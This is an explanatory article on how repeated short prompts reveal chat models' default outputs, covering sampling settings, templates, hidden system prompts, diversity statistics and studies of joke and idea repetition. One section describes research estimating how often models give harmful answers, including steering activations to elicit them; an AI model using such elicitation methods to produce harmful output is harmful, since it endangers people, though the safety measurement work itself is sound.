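# What repeated minimal prompts reveal about the default behaviour of chat language models

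## How a short message becomes an answer, and what counts as a default

A chat language model is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that writes a reply to whatever a person types. Most messages narrow the reply a good deal, since a question about tax gets an answer about tax. A minimal prompt, meaning a message of a few words or less, leaves the content of the answer almost wholly to the model. Suppose someone opens a hundred fresh conversations with one model, types "Tell me a joke" into each, and reads the same joke about atoms sixty times. (The numbers are invented, though researchers have run experiments much like this one.)

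A reader might use those sixty jokes to learn why one joke keeps coming up, or only to predict what the next user will get. Perhaps the joke appeared often in the text the model learned from. Perhaps the company's later training rewarded safe, familiar jokes until few others were left, or instructions that the user never sees steer the model towards it. The count alone can't separate these explanations, and how far it helps depends on what happens between the message and the answer.

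### From probabilities to words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. Software turns each token into a number before passing it to the model. In OpenAI's guide for gpt-oss, its family of openly downloadable models, the text "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight tokens, and the digit 2 is number 17 both times.

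The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks one token at random, in proportion to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again. A joke of thirty tokens takes thirty picks, and the probability of the whole joke is the product of the probabilities of the thirty tokens picked.

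Temperature is a setting that makes sampling more varied when high and more concentrated on likely words when low. It multiplies the logarithm of each probability by 1/T, in the definition that *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) gives, and the software then rescales the results so that they add up to one again. That amounts to raising each probability to a power:

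new probability of token i = p(i)^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p(j)^(1/T) over all tokens j)

Suppose three possible answers, each one token long, have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, giving 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 2 takes their square roots, and dividing by the sum again gives a flatter distribution of about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. As the temperature approaches zero, the first answer's probability approaches 1. This limit is called greedy decoding, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) works through it with a similar example. An experimenter can therefore move the most likely answer's share from 42% to 100% without changing the model. If a model tells the same joke a hundred times at temperature zero, that shows only that each token of the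 joke was the most likely at its step, perhaps by a narrow margin.

Top-p, a second common setting, cuts off the unlikely end of the list. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed it as nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. The software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With p at 0.8, the other two answers in the three-answer example rise to 0.625 and 0.375, and the third, which the model would otherwise give one time in five, never appears, however many sessions the experimenter runs. The number of tokens kept depends on how certain the model is. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a p of 0.9 keeps only "4" after "2 + 2 =" but might keep more than fifty tokens after "I enjoy eating".

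Both settings act on one token at a time, so the arithmetic above is exact only for one-token answers. For example, a model might open with "Why" half the time and then always tell the same joke, and otherwise open with "A" and tell one of ten equally likely jokes. The "Why" joke is then ten times as common as any other. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 doesn't change these probabilities, because whenever the model has more than one option for the next token, the options are equally likely. If temperature applied to whole jokes, the "Why" joke would rise from 50% to about 91%.

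Outsiders can no longer adjust these settings on many current models. OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, lists temperature and top-p as ignored on Claude Sonnet 5 in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling parameters, according to a user's table in the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. A share measured on such a model therefore reflects the settings the company chose.

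### What reaches the model besides the message

Developers first train a chat model only to continue text, which produces a base model. If someone types "hi" into a base model, it continues a document that might begin with "hi", such as a forum post or a page of dialogue. Developers then turn the base model into a chat assistant through post-training, which uses example conversations and judgements of the model's answers.

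The assistant still continues text, but the text is now a transcript. A chat template wraps each message in fixed markers that identify the speaker. Templates differ between models. Among the five open models listed in *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), Mistral's template puts the user's message between bracketed tags, Llama 3.1's gives every speaker a header, and an older DeepSeek chat model's uses just the plain words "User" and "Assistant". In the format for gpt-oss, a bare "hi" is surrounded by four special markers and two role names. The last of these opens the assistant's turn, and the model's first token follows it.

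The user's message usually follows a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or operator that the user often can't see. OpenAI now splits these instructions between a "system" and a "developer" message. The most basic system message in the gpt-oss guide states that the model is ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI, and gives its knowledge cutoff, today's date and how hard it should reason. Because the date changes, "hi" on Monday and "hi" on Tuesday are different inputs. Some software adds a system prompt when nobody has written one. For example, the tokenizer of Dream-7B, an open model described in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), inserts "You are a helpful assistant." by default.

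"Hi" therefore never reaches a chat model alone in ordinary use, and what an experimenter samples from is

p(answer | system prompt, template, message)

which reads as the probability of an answer given everything to the right of the bar. Default behaviour, in the sense used from here on, is this spread of answers to a minimal prompt under stated settings, temperature and top-p included. Change the system prompt and the same model has a different default.

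The wrapper's effect varies with the behaviour being measured. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compares eight pairs of base and post-trained models, none larger than 9 billion parameters, under three conditions: the base model on plain text, the post-trained model on plain text, and the post-trained model inside its chat template. On prompts that invited the model to describe itself, disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" appeared in 12%, 36% and 53% of answers, respectively. The first increase comes from post-training, since the format was the same, and the second comes from the template alone. Maczan also tried prompts closer to minimal ones, such as "There is no user request. Generate." Another language model scored how strongly each of the resulting texts referred to the model itself, from 0 to 2. The averages were 0.04, 0.09 and 0.63, so nearly all of the increase came with the template.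 The scoring model's verdicts on disclaimers matched a human's on all 87 texts checked. Whether far larger models respond as strongly to their templates is an open question.

Other habits hardly depend on the template. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that sycophancy, the tendency to go along with an answer that somebody suggests, did not appear when base models were given their post-trained counterparts' templates, or vanish when post-trained models were run without theirs. The format still had some effect, as plain speaker labels changed whose suggestion one base model, OLMo-2, followed most. The template can have a large effect on the content of open-ended answers. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, found that metaphors about time mostly fell into two themes with the template and scattered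 without it.

System prompts can supply specific wording in an answer. Anthropic publishes a version of the system prompt for its Claude apps, and Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the text for Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor's. The new prompt includes instructions to give brief, focused responses and not to use the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". It also includes a sample exchange in which a parent requests a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the model declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl. When Willison tried the parent's request, the model offered the axolotl in almost the same words. Someone who sampled that request a hundred times in the app without having read the prompt could easily attribute the repeated axolotls to training.

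### Two ways of repeating a prompt

A session is one conversation, and the model's input for each reply includes all earlier messages in that conversation. An experimenter can send a prompt once in each of a hundred sessions or a hundred times in one session.

The first design is separate-session sampling, in which each answer is an independent draw from the same distribution, p(answer | system prompt, template, message). The share of sessions with the atom joke therefore estimates that joke's probability.

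In the second design, same-session repetition, the transcript grows, and the third reply comes from

p(answer 3 | system prompt, template, message, answer 1, message, answer 2, message)

The fourth reply is conditioned on an even longer list of earlier messages. A hundred replies in the same conversation are therefore single draws from a hundred distributions, each shaped by the replies before it.

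In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs, using 30 separate sessions and 30 turns of one session. Asked for a random digit in fresh sessions, GPT-4o answered 7 about 70% of the time. When it could see its earlier digits, it spread its answers almost evenly, at roughly 10% for each digit. Both figures are valid, but only the first describes what a new user would see, because the even spread depends on the model being asked for randomness with its previous answers in view. A growing transcript can also narrow the output. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase tends to become more probable each time it recurs in the text, creating a feedback loop.

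Separate-session sampling needs every session to start from the same place, but consumer apps often don't provide that, partly because of memory. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for the Claude apps describe a memory that Claude reads and updates during conversations, on by default for individual plans. If the memory records that the user keeps asking for jokes, session 50 is no longer independent of session 49. Incognito chats stay out of memory. In the second design, the Claude apps summarise earlier messages when a chat approaches its length limit, so after a very long run of repeats, the replies may no longer be conditioned on the literal transcript.

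Hidden system prompts are harder to avoid. Anthropic's *System prompts* page explains that the published text is used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use versions the company doesn't publish. Even so, this spring Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic the only major lab to publish such prompts. The app prompt does not apply to the API, the interface through which programmers send messages to a model. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, with safety instructions in the system prompt, than through the API without a system prompt. Kwon and Zou used only openly downloadable models, partly so that no hidden prompt could affect the results.

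The third problem is change over time. Anthropic revised the app prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 on January 18, 2026, three months after the first version, but kept the model's name. The API changes less, but Anthropic's *Release Notes* for developers record that the company once changed the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models. On OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page, the name "gpt-5.5" points to a snapshot dated April 23, 2026. Recording the date along with the name would help an experimenter who wants repeatable results. If the prompt changes halfway through the hundred joke sessions and the atom joke's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the joke will still appear in about sixty sessions, but 60% is not the default rate under either prompt.

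### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out reasoning before the answer, and the user sees little or none of it. gpt-oss puts the reasoning in an "analysis" channel and the reply in a "final" channel. On Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning is always on, and the API omits its text from the response by default, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as models that cannot run with reasoning set to "none".

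For these models the software samples two things in a row, first a stretch of reasoning r and then an answer that depends on it. The share of atom jokes that an experimenter counts is a sum over all the reasoning that might have come first:

p(answer | input) = the sum over every r of p(r | input) × p(answer | input, r)

Two models with the same visible spread can therefore work quite differently. One might reason in nearly the same way every time and then vary in which joke it writes, while another might settle on a joke during the reasoning and mostly copy it into the visible reply. For the same reason, a study should state the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons. The default was high on Claude Opus 5 and is medium on Claude Opus 5.5, so a comparison that leaves it unset runs the two models at different levels of effort.

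Repeating a message within one session also complicates comparisons between models, because some keep their earlier reasoning in context and others don't. OpenAI tells developers to drop gpt-oss's earlier reasoning after each final answer, except when tool calls are involved, so by the third "hi" the model's context contains its two previous greetings but not the reasoning that produced them. Claude Opus 5.5 can carry earlier reasoning forward within a conversation, so the same hundred repeats can condition it on that reasoning as well as on its past answers.

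## What a set of repeated answers can establish statistically

In the joke experiment, now with new invented numbers, 71 of the 100 jokes from separate sessions feature atoms, 19 a scarecrow and 10 a skeleton.

### Modal share and effective number of answers

The modal share is the fraction of answers in the most common category, here 71%. Chance alone can move it by several points from one batch of sessions to the next, so a study should report a 95% confidence interval along with it. If many experimenters repeated the study and each computed such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Wilson's version of the interval collects every possible true rate q that lies close enough to the observed share:

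|0.71 − q| ≤ 1.96 × √(q × (1 − q) ÷ 100)

The values of q that pass range from about 61% to 79%. Four times as many sessions would cut the interval's width by about half. The formula assumes independent draws, so it applies to separate sessions but not to a hundred repeats in one conversation.

A common shortcut replaces q under the root with the observed 0.71, which gives an interval of 62% to 80%. That is close enough here, but the shortcut fails when one answer is very dominant. If all 100 sessions produced the atom joke, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if no other joke were possible, while Wilson's interval would run from about 96% to 100%. The shortcut relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. Comparing models takes even more sessions. If a second model tells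 the atom joke in 60 sessions out of 100, the gap between the models is 11 points, plus or minus about 13, so the two may not differ at all.

The modal share ignores how the other 29 answers are distributed. The effective number of answers takes them into account, as the number of equally common answers that would be as varied as the observed set. Researchers compute it in two ways:

1 ÷ (sum of squared shares) = 1 ÷ (0.71² + 0.19² + 0.10²) = 1 ÷ 0.5502 ≈ 1.82

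exp(entropy) = exp(−0.71 ln 0.71 − 0.19 ln 0.19 − 0.10 ln 0.10) = exp(0.789) ≈ 2.20

The sum of squares is the chance, about 55%, that two answers drawn at random from the set are the same joke. Squaring shrinks small shares, so that formula mostly reflects the common answers, while entropy gives rare ones more weight. A study therefore has to state which formula it used. With 100 sessions, the 1.82 has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way.

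Different distributions of answers can give the same value for either number. Two jokes split 66 to 34 would give 1.81 by the first formula, almost the same as the three jokes here. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) use the entropy version and read it together with the top share, because a value near two can come from two equally common answers or from one dominant answer and many rare ones.

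### Answers that never appeared

None of the 100 sessions produced a knock-knock joke. If the model tells one with probability p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^100. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 0.03, so the data are compatible with any rate up to about 3%. By the rule of three, the upper limit after n sessions without an occurrence is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three thousand sessions without a knock-knock joke would lower the limit to 0.1%, which would still allow up to a thousand such jokes among a million users who type the same request.

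The rule of three works for an answer that the experimenter named in advance. To estimate how often the model gives answers that nobody thought of, statisticians use the Good-Turing estimate, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. The joke from any one of the hundred sessions would be new to the other 99 only if it appeared once in the whole set, so the share of such jokes estimates the chance that one more session produces a joke not yet seen.

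No joke in the example appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero. There could still be a fourth joke, because one with a true rate of 1% would be missing from 37% of such experiments.

If the ten skeleton jokes were really ten different jokes that the experimenter had lumped together as "other", the modal share would still be 71%, but the Good-Turing estimate would be 10%. The effective number would rise only from 1.82 to 1.85 by the sum of squares, but from 2.20 to 2.77 by entropy. Even 2.77 is probably too low. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) points out that entropy computed from observed frequencies underestimates diversity when many kinds of answer remain unseen. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the Good-Turing figure to correct for this when sorting model answers by meaning. A rough correction divides the twelve jokes seen by the 90%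 of probability they are estimated to cover, giving a total of about 13 different jokes. This is probably also an underestimate, because the unseen jokes are likely to be rarer than the seen ones.

### One wording or many

All these figures describe one wording. Other people type "joke please" or "say something funny", and a thousand sessions with "Tell me a joke" hardly help to predict what they will get. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for the error of an average over several wordings. Keeping only the parts that matter here, with V wordings and R sessions for each,

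variance of the average = (variance between wordings) ÷ V + (variance within a wording) ÷ (V × R)

Running more sessions reduces only the sampling error. Suppose the atom joke's share averages 71% over all reasonable wordings, with a standard deviation of 10 points between them. A thousand sessions with one wording reduce the sampling error to 1.4 points, but the result is still typically about 10 points away from the overall average. Ten wordings with a hundred sessions each use the same number of sessions and bring the total error down to about 3.5 points. Messing found the same problem in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of model answers. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the data grew, because they became narrower without allowing for other sources of error.

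The ten-wording design also lets the experimenter separate the two kinds of variation. The experimenter computes the atom joke's share for each wording and then the variance of the ten shares. If their standard deviation is 11 points, the variance is 121. Sampling error accounts for about 20 of that, since a share based on 100 sessions has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The remaining 101 is the variance between wordings, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 points.

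Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They gave 12 models 10 prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle, and ran each combination of model and prompt 100 times. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of the ideas, the model for 41%, and repeated sampling of the same model with the same prompt for 11%. The remaining 12% came from prompts that worked better on some models than on others. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for only 4% of the variance and repeated sampling for 34%. One prompt gave the model a creative persona and another told it to avoid generic ideas, so rephrasing alone would probably account for less than 36% of the variance in originality.

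The effect of wording varies widely between studies. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score. But Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that innocent rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Messing recommends running a small pilot that varies every factor likely to matter, then spending the budget on the factors that produce the most variation. Kwon and Zou made a simpler check and found that their results held across random splits of their 36 opening prompts.

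Some studies test wordings at temperature zero to remove sampling noise. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a design that tests 30 wordings this way and, separately, one wording with 10 random seeds. But when the answer is one word, temperature zero shows only the most likely word. A rewording that lowers that word's probability from 95% to 55% would therefore leave the output unchanged, while one that lowers it from 51% to 49% could change it.

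It is also unclear which wordings count as variants of the same prompt. Messing's method requires all variants to measure the same thing, which is easy to arrange for a long exam question. With a minimal prompt, changing one word can change half the message, and "hi" and "good evening" may call for different replies. A researcher needs many wordings to describe how a model greets strangers, but only one to describe how it replies to exactly "hi".

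### Deciding that two answers are the same

Counting atom jokes requires a rule for which answers count as the same joke. Exact matching treats two answers as the same only if their text is identical, perhaps after software has removed capitals and final punctuation. It is easy to apply, anyone can repeat it, and it works well for a digit or a single word, but it treats almost all longer answers as different. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), nearly every run at temperature 0.7 produced a new text. Haase and colleagues found that 99.5% of GPT-5.1's ideas for the plastic bottle were unique strings, though some may have expressed the same idea. Exact matching would also inflate the Good-Turing estimate, since each atom joke with a slightly different opening would count as an answer that appeared only once.

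Human coders can recognise the same meaning in different wording, but they are slow. They also disagree, so a study normally has two people code the same answers and reports how far their agreement exceeds chance. If three categories have shares of 71%, 19% and 10%, two coders who labelled at random in those proportions would agree 55% of the time. If the real coders agree on 90% of the answers, Cohen's kappa is (90 − 55) ÷ (100 − 55), or about 0.78, which means their agreement is 78% of the way from chance to perfect.

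With hundreds of thousands of answers, researchers usually have another model label them. Kwon and Zou had gpt-oss-120b assign a category and subcategory to each of their 256,000 texts, dropped the 3.8% that it could not label, and checked that their main findings held with other labelling models. Such checks matter because the choice of model can affect the results. In Messing's safety analysis, the choice among three judging models accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and a further 17% came from judges disagreeing about particular items. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from several providers scored the same set of calls, and only 34% of the variation in scores came from differences between the calls. Those scores covered traits such as integrity, though, which are much harder to judge than whether an answer is a joke about atoms.

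The fourth method, embedding similarity, uses numerical representations of two texts to score how close they are in meaning. It needs no list of categories, but someone has to choose the score above which two answers count as the same, and Schaeffer and colleagues dispute one such threshold. Similarity scores alone also don't sort answers into groups. An atom joke may resemble a chemistry joke, and the chemistry joke may resemble a teacher joke, even if the atom and teacher jokes have little in common.

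The counting rule can change the result more than sampling error does. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label what time was compared to in each of 750 answers, some of which gave several metaphors. Counting every comparison gave an effective number of comparisons of 6.23, while counting only the 617 answers that settled on one gave 1.86. For short requests with a handful of typical answers, a sensible approach is to have a model label everything, have people check a random sample, and publish the rule for difficult cases.

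### Outputs too rare to sample

By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million sessions in which the output never appears. With an open model, researchers can calculate the probability of one exact sentence, however rare, by multiplying its token probabilities instead of sampling. That doesn't work for a kind of answer that the model could phrase in thousands of ways.

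Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, approach the problem by extrapolating from many prompts. They define a prompt's elicitation probability p as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour of interest. In their main test, the prompts were attempts to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. They turned each p into a score,

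ψ = −log(−log p)

and relied on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with floods and other extremes. In many cases, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a nearly straight line once ψ is high enough. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 prompts and extended it to predict the highest elicitation probability among as many as 90,000.

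These forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores and not just the highest, did worse and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. The forecast depends on only ten prompts and assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. For someone studying one short message, it is mainly useful for estimating how bad the worst of many possible rewordings might be.

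Angell and colleagues studied a case closer to repeated sampling, with a fixed prompt and a rare answer. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A judging model decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged an average of one answer in 10,000, those errors alone would give 63% of the requests at least one flagged answer. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge raised fewer false alarms than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

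To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose the original gives a certain answer once in 10,000 sessions and the altered version gives it once in 10. Then 500 samples from the altered version contain about 50 such answers, each counts as 1/1,000, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep the original model and repeatedly shift sampling towards half-finished answers that look likely to end in the rare event. Both methods use the model's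 internal activations, so outsiders can't apply them to a closed model.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of runaway output, such as extremely long answers. Their method needs only prompts and replies, and they tested it on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models. It works in stages. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth of the prompts and searches near them for worse ones, three stages reach events with a probability of about one in a thousand. The randomness comes from artificially generated prompts, since greedy decoding fixes the open-ended part of the answer. They therefore caution against reading the probabilities as rates that real users would see.

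### Why temperature zero still gives differing answers

Answers to the same prompt often differ even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token and so should give the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 1,000 answers from the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long and generated at temperature zero. There were 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 of the answers went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

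The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the graphics chip adds up numbers for each request. The user's answer then depends on how busy the server is. The rounding differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied they can change which one comes first, and everything after that token may change as well. Thinking Machines rejects the popular explanation that results vary because the chip's parallel parts finish in random order, having repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip with identical results.

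When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 texts were identical. The rewritten version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for a test job on a smaller model.

When only exact matches count as the same answer, the most common answer made up just 7.8% of the original run, though the first difference was in how the answers named the same birthplace. A thirty-token joke has far fewer chances to diverge than a 1,000-token biography, but hidden reasoning adds more, since a model may write thousands of tokens before its joke. Rounding also affects sampling above temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding shifts token probabilities most when they are between 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all when they are near 0 or 1. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that even for the one-letter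 prompt "x", GPT-4.1's next-token probabilities fluctuated over two weeks of identical requests.

### What a study must disclose

To repeat the joke experiment, another researcher would need the exact message, including capitals and punctuation, along with the system prompt, chat template, memory, model snapshot, dates, and sampling and reasoning settings. The report should also give the length limit, the company that ran the model and the settings that company fixed. OpenAI returns a "system_fingerprint" field, which is easy to record and helps track changes on OpenAI's side, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026).

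A study should state how many sessions it ran for each wording, how many failed or ended in a refusal, and how it handled them. Haase and colleagues, for example, report that they excluded 130 of 12,000 responses because the scoring service timed out. If a model annotated the answers, the study should report the model's name, its instructions, and how well it agreed with people. The researchers should also publish the raw answers, as Kwon and Zou did with all 256,000 of theirs. Someone who thinks that two atom jokes counted as one are different can then recount them without running the model again, which may be impossible once the company has withdrawn it.

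## The same short request in many separate sessions

### Jokes, stories and digits

*ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (Jentzsch and Kersting, 2023) reports a real version of the invented joke experiment. In the first three months of that year, the researchers asked ChatGPT for a joke about a thousand times, always in a new conversation, using ten wordings such as "I would love to hear a joke." OpenAI had no official API for ChatGPT at the time, so a program entered the requests into the web service, which accepted 74 an hour. The researchers therefore couldn't set the temperature or see any hidden instructions. One wording, "do you know any good jokes?", sometimes produced several jokes at once, which brought the total to 1,008 jokes.

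There were 348 different answers by exact matching. Removing openers such as "How about this one" and stray line breaks left 128. When different versions of the same pun were merged, 25 jokes made up about 90% of the total. (The paper gives the exact number of answers containing these jokes as 917 in one place and 909 in another.) An ordinary web search finds all 25 in the same wording.

The most common joke, about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field, appeared 140 times. Jokes about a tomato, a maths book and atoms appeared 122, 121 and 119 times. The modal share was only 14%, far below the 71% in the invented example, but these four jokes made up half of all the answers. The effective number of jokes, calculated from the published counts by the sum of squares, is between 11 and 14. These figures pool all ten wordings, but Jentzsch and Kersting noticed no difference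 between the wordings, apart from the one that produced several jokes.

The researchers suspected that ChatGPT drew its jokes from a stored list, but dropped the idea because some of the 25 most common jokes appeared fewer than 20 times, and a random pick from a list would make all the jokes about equally common. This rules out only an even pick, because the model could still choose some jokes on a list more often than others. The odd answers outside the top 25 are better evidence against a stored list. In two of them, a man puts his money in a blender to make time fly, which combines a joke about money in a freezer with one about a watch in a blender. Nobody is likely to have stored that joke, so the model probably assembled it.

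Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, looked for a similar narrowing in stories. Mode collapse means that answers concentrate on a few types when many would be acceptable. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator that can become more repetitive during training. Hamilton compared three OpenAI models. The oldest, davinci-instruct-beta, had learned to follow instructions from examples. OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-003 on human preferences between answers, and had tuned gpt-3.5-turbo further for conversation.

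Each model wrote 1,458 stories of up to 400 tokens at temperature 1, each from a different prompt. The prompts combined a type of story and an audience with a description of the supposed author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, so a model that used the descriptions should have produced quite different stories. Hamilton then used software to group the stories into topics by shared vocabulary. Most stories from the two older models fell into no coherent topic. Those from gpt-3.5-turbo fell into many narrow topics, such as "kofi, tree, village, man", whichever author the prompt described. The names Amara, Rachel and Mary also kept recurring.

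Hamilton gives no counts for the names and judged many of the topics by reading them, so the study is better evidence that the newest model repeated itself than of how much it did. Unlike the joke counts, the study shows that the repetition persisted despite deliberate changes to the prompt.

Random digits are easier to judge than jokes or stories, because a fair draw produces each digit 10% of the time. Vo and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose 7 in 70% of sessions, which is clearly skewed, since even with only 30 sessions the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 83%. Most open-ended requests have no such standard. Nobody knows how varied a thousand jokes should be, and this is the main difficulty with the largest study of open-ended requests.

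### Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took the prompts for *Artificial Hivemind* from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They kept harmless English messages of 15 to 200 characters sent to GPT-4 models. They then used GPT-4o to filter out greetings, questions about the model itself and requests with a single right answer. That left 26,070 open-ended requests, including "Name one meaning of life" and "Write a May the 4th joke". The length limit and the greeting filter remove messages like "hi", so most of the remaining prompts are short requests that specify the form but leave the content open.

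The main experiments use 100 of the requests. Jiang and colleagues had 86 people judge how open-ended these were, with three people rating each request. By majority vote, 89 were open-ended. The raters thought a request allowed more than 20 reasonable answers in 35% of the individual judgements but fewer than three in 19%, so some repetition would be unsurprising from any writer.

More than 70 models answered each request 50 times at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and the main results cover 25 of them. For each combination of model and request, Jiang and colleagues averaged the embedding similarity of the 1,225 possible pairs of answers. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of these combinations, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

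Across all the models in the appendix, the figure is 70% rather than 79%. It ranges from 20% for Qwen2-0.5B, one of the smallest, to 92% for qwen-max, a large commercial model from the same family. Small models may vary more partly because they stray from the request, and a similarity score can't distinguish that from a wider range of ideas.

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which is meant to increase variety. It drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction (here a tenth) of the most likely token's, so experimenters can raise the temperature without producing nonsense. At temperature 2, fewer pairs of responses were near-copies, with similarity above 0.9, but 81% of all pairs still exceeded 0.7 and 61.2% exceeded 0.8.

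Changing the wording had little effect either. GPT-4.1 wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 requests, and 42 models answered every version 20 times. The average similarity was 0.82 between answers to the same wording and 0.78 between answers to the original and answers to a paraphrase.

The paper's title refers to its comparison between models. Averaged over the requests, the similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, the answers from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o had a similarity of 0.88 to each other, 0.81 to DeepSeek-V3's and 0.75 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Some wording was identical. Asked for a motto for a self-help page, qwen-max and qwen-plus both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Those two models come from the same company, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which come from different companies,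 both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases.

For each request, another test pooled the 1,250 answers from the 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight different models, though all 50 could have come from one if each model's answers had been distinct from the other models' answers.

The best-known example in the paper is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers on a flat map that places similar texts near each other. Two regions stood out, a larger one centred on time as a river and a smaller one centred on time as a weaver.

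### How similar two different ideas look

In their September 2026 re-evaluation, Schaeffer and colleagues object to the comparison with randomly paired answers. Such a pair might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen, which share no subject, vocabulary or format. Any two sensible answers to the same request would be more alike than that, whoever wrote them. The researchers argue that a fairer baseline is the similarity between two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Only similarity above that baseline can count as evidence that the ideas themselves repeat.

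Jiang and colleagues shared the answers of 43 open models, and Schaeffer and colleagues used them to estimate the floor in two ways. For 50 requests, they used software to cluster the answers by their embeddings and kept only pairs from different clusters, which had a median similarity of 0.72. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each and assigned every answer to one core idea, without using embeddings. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70.

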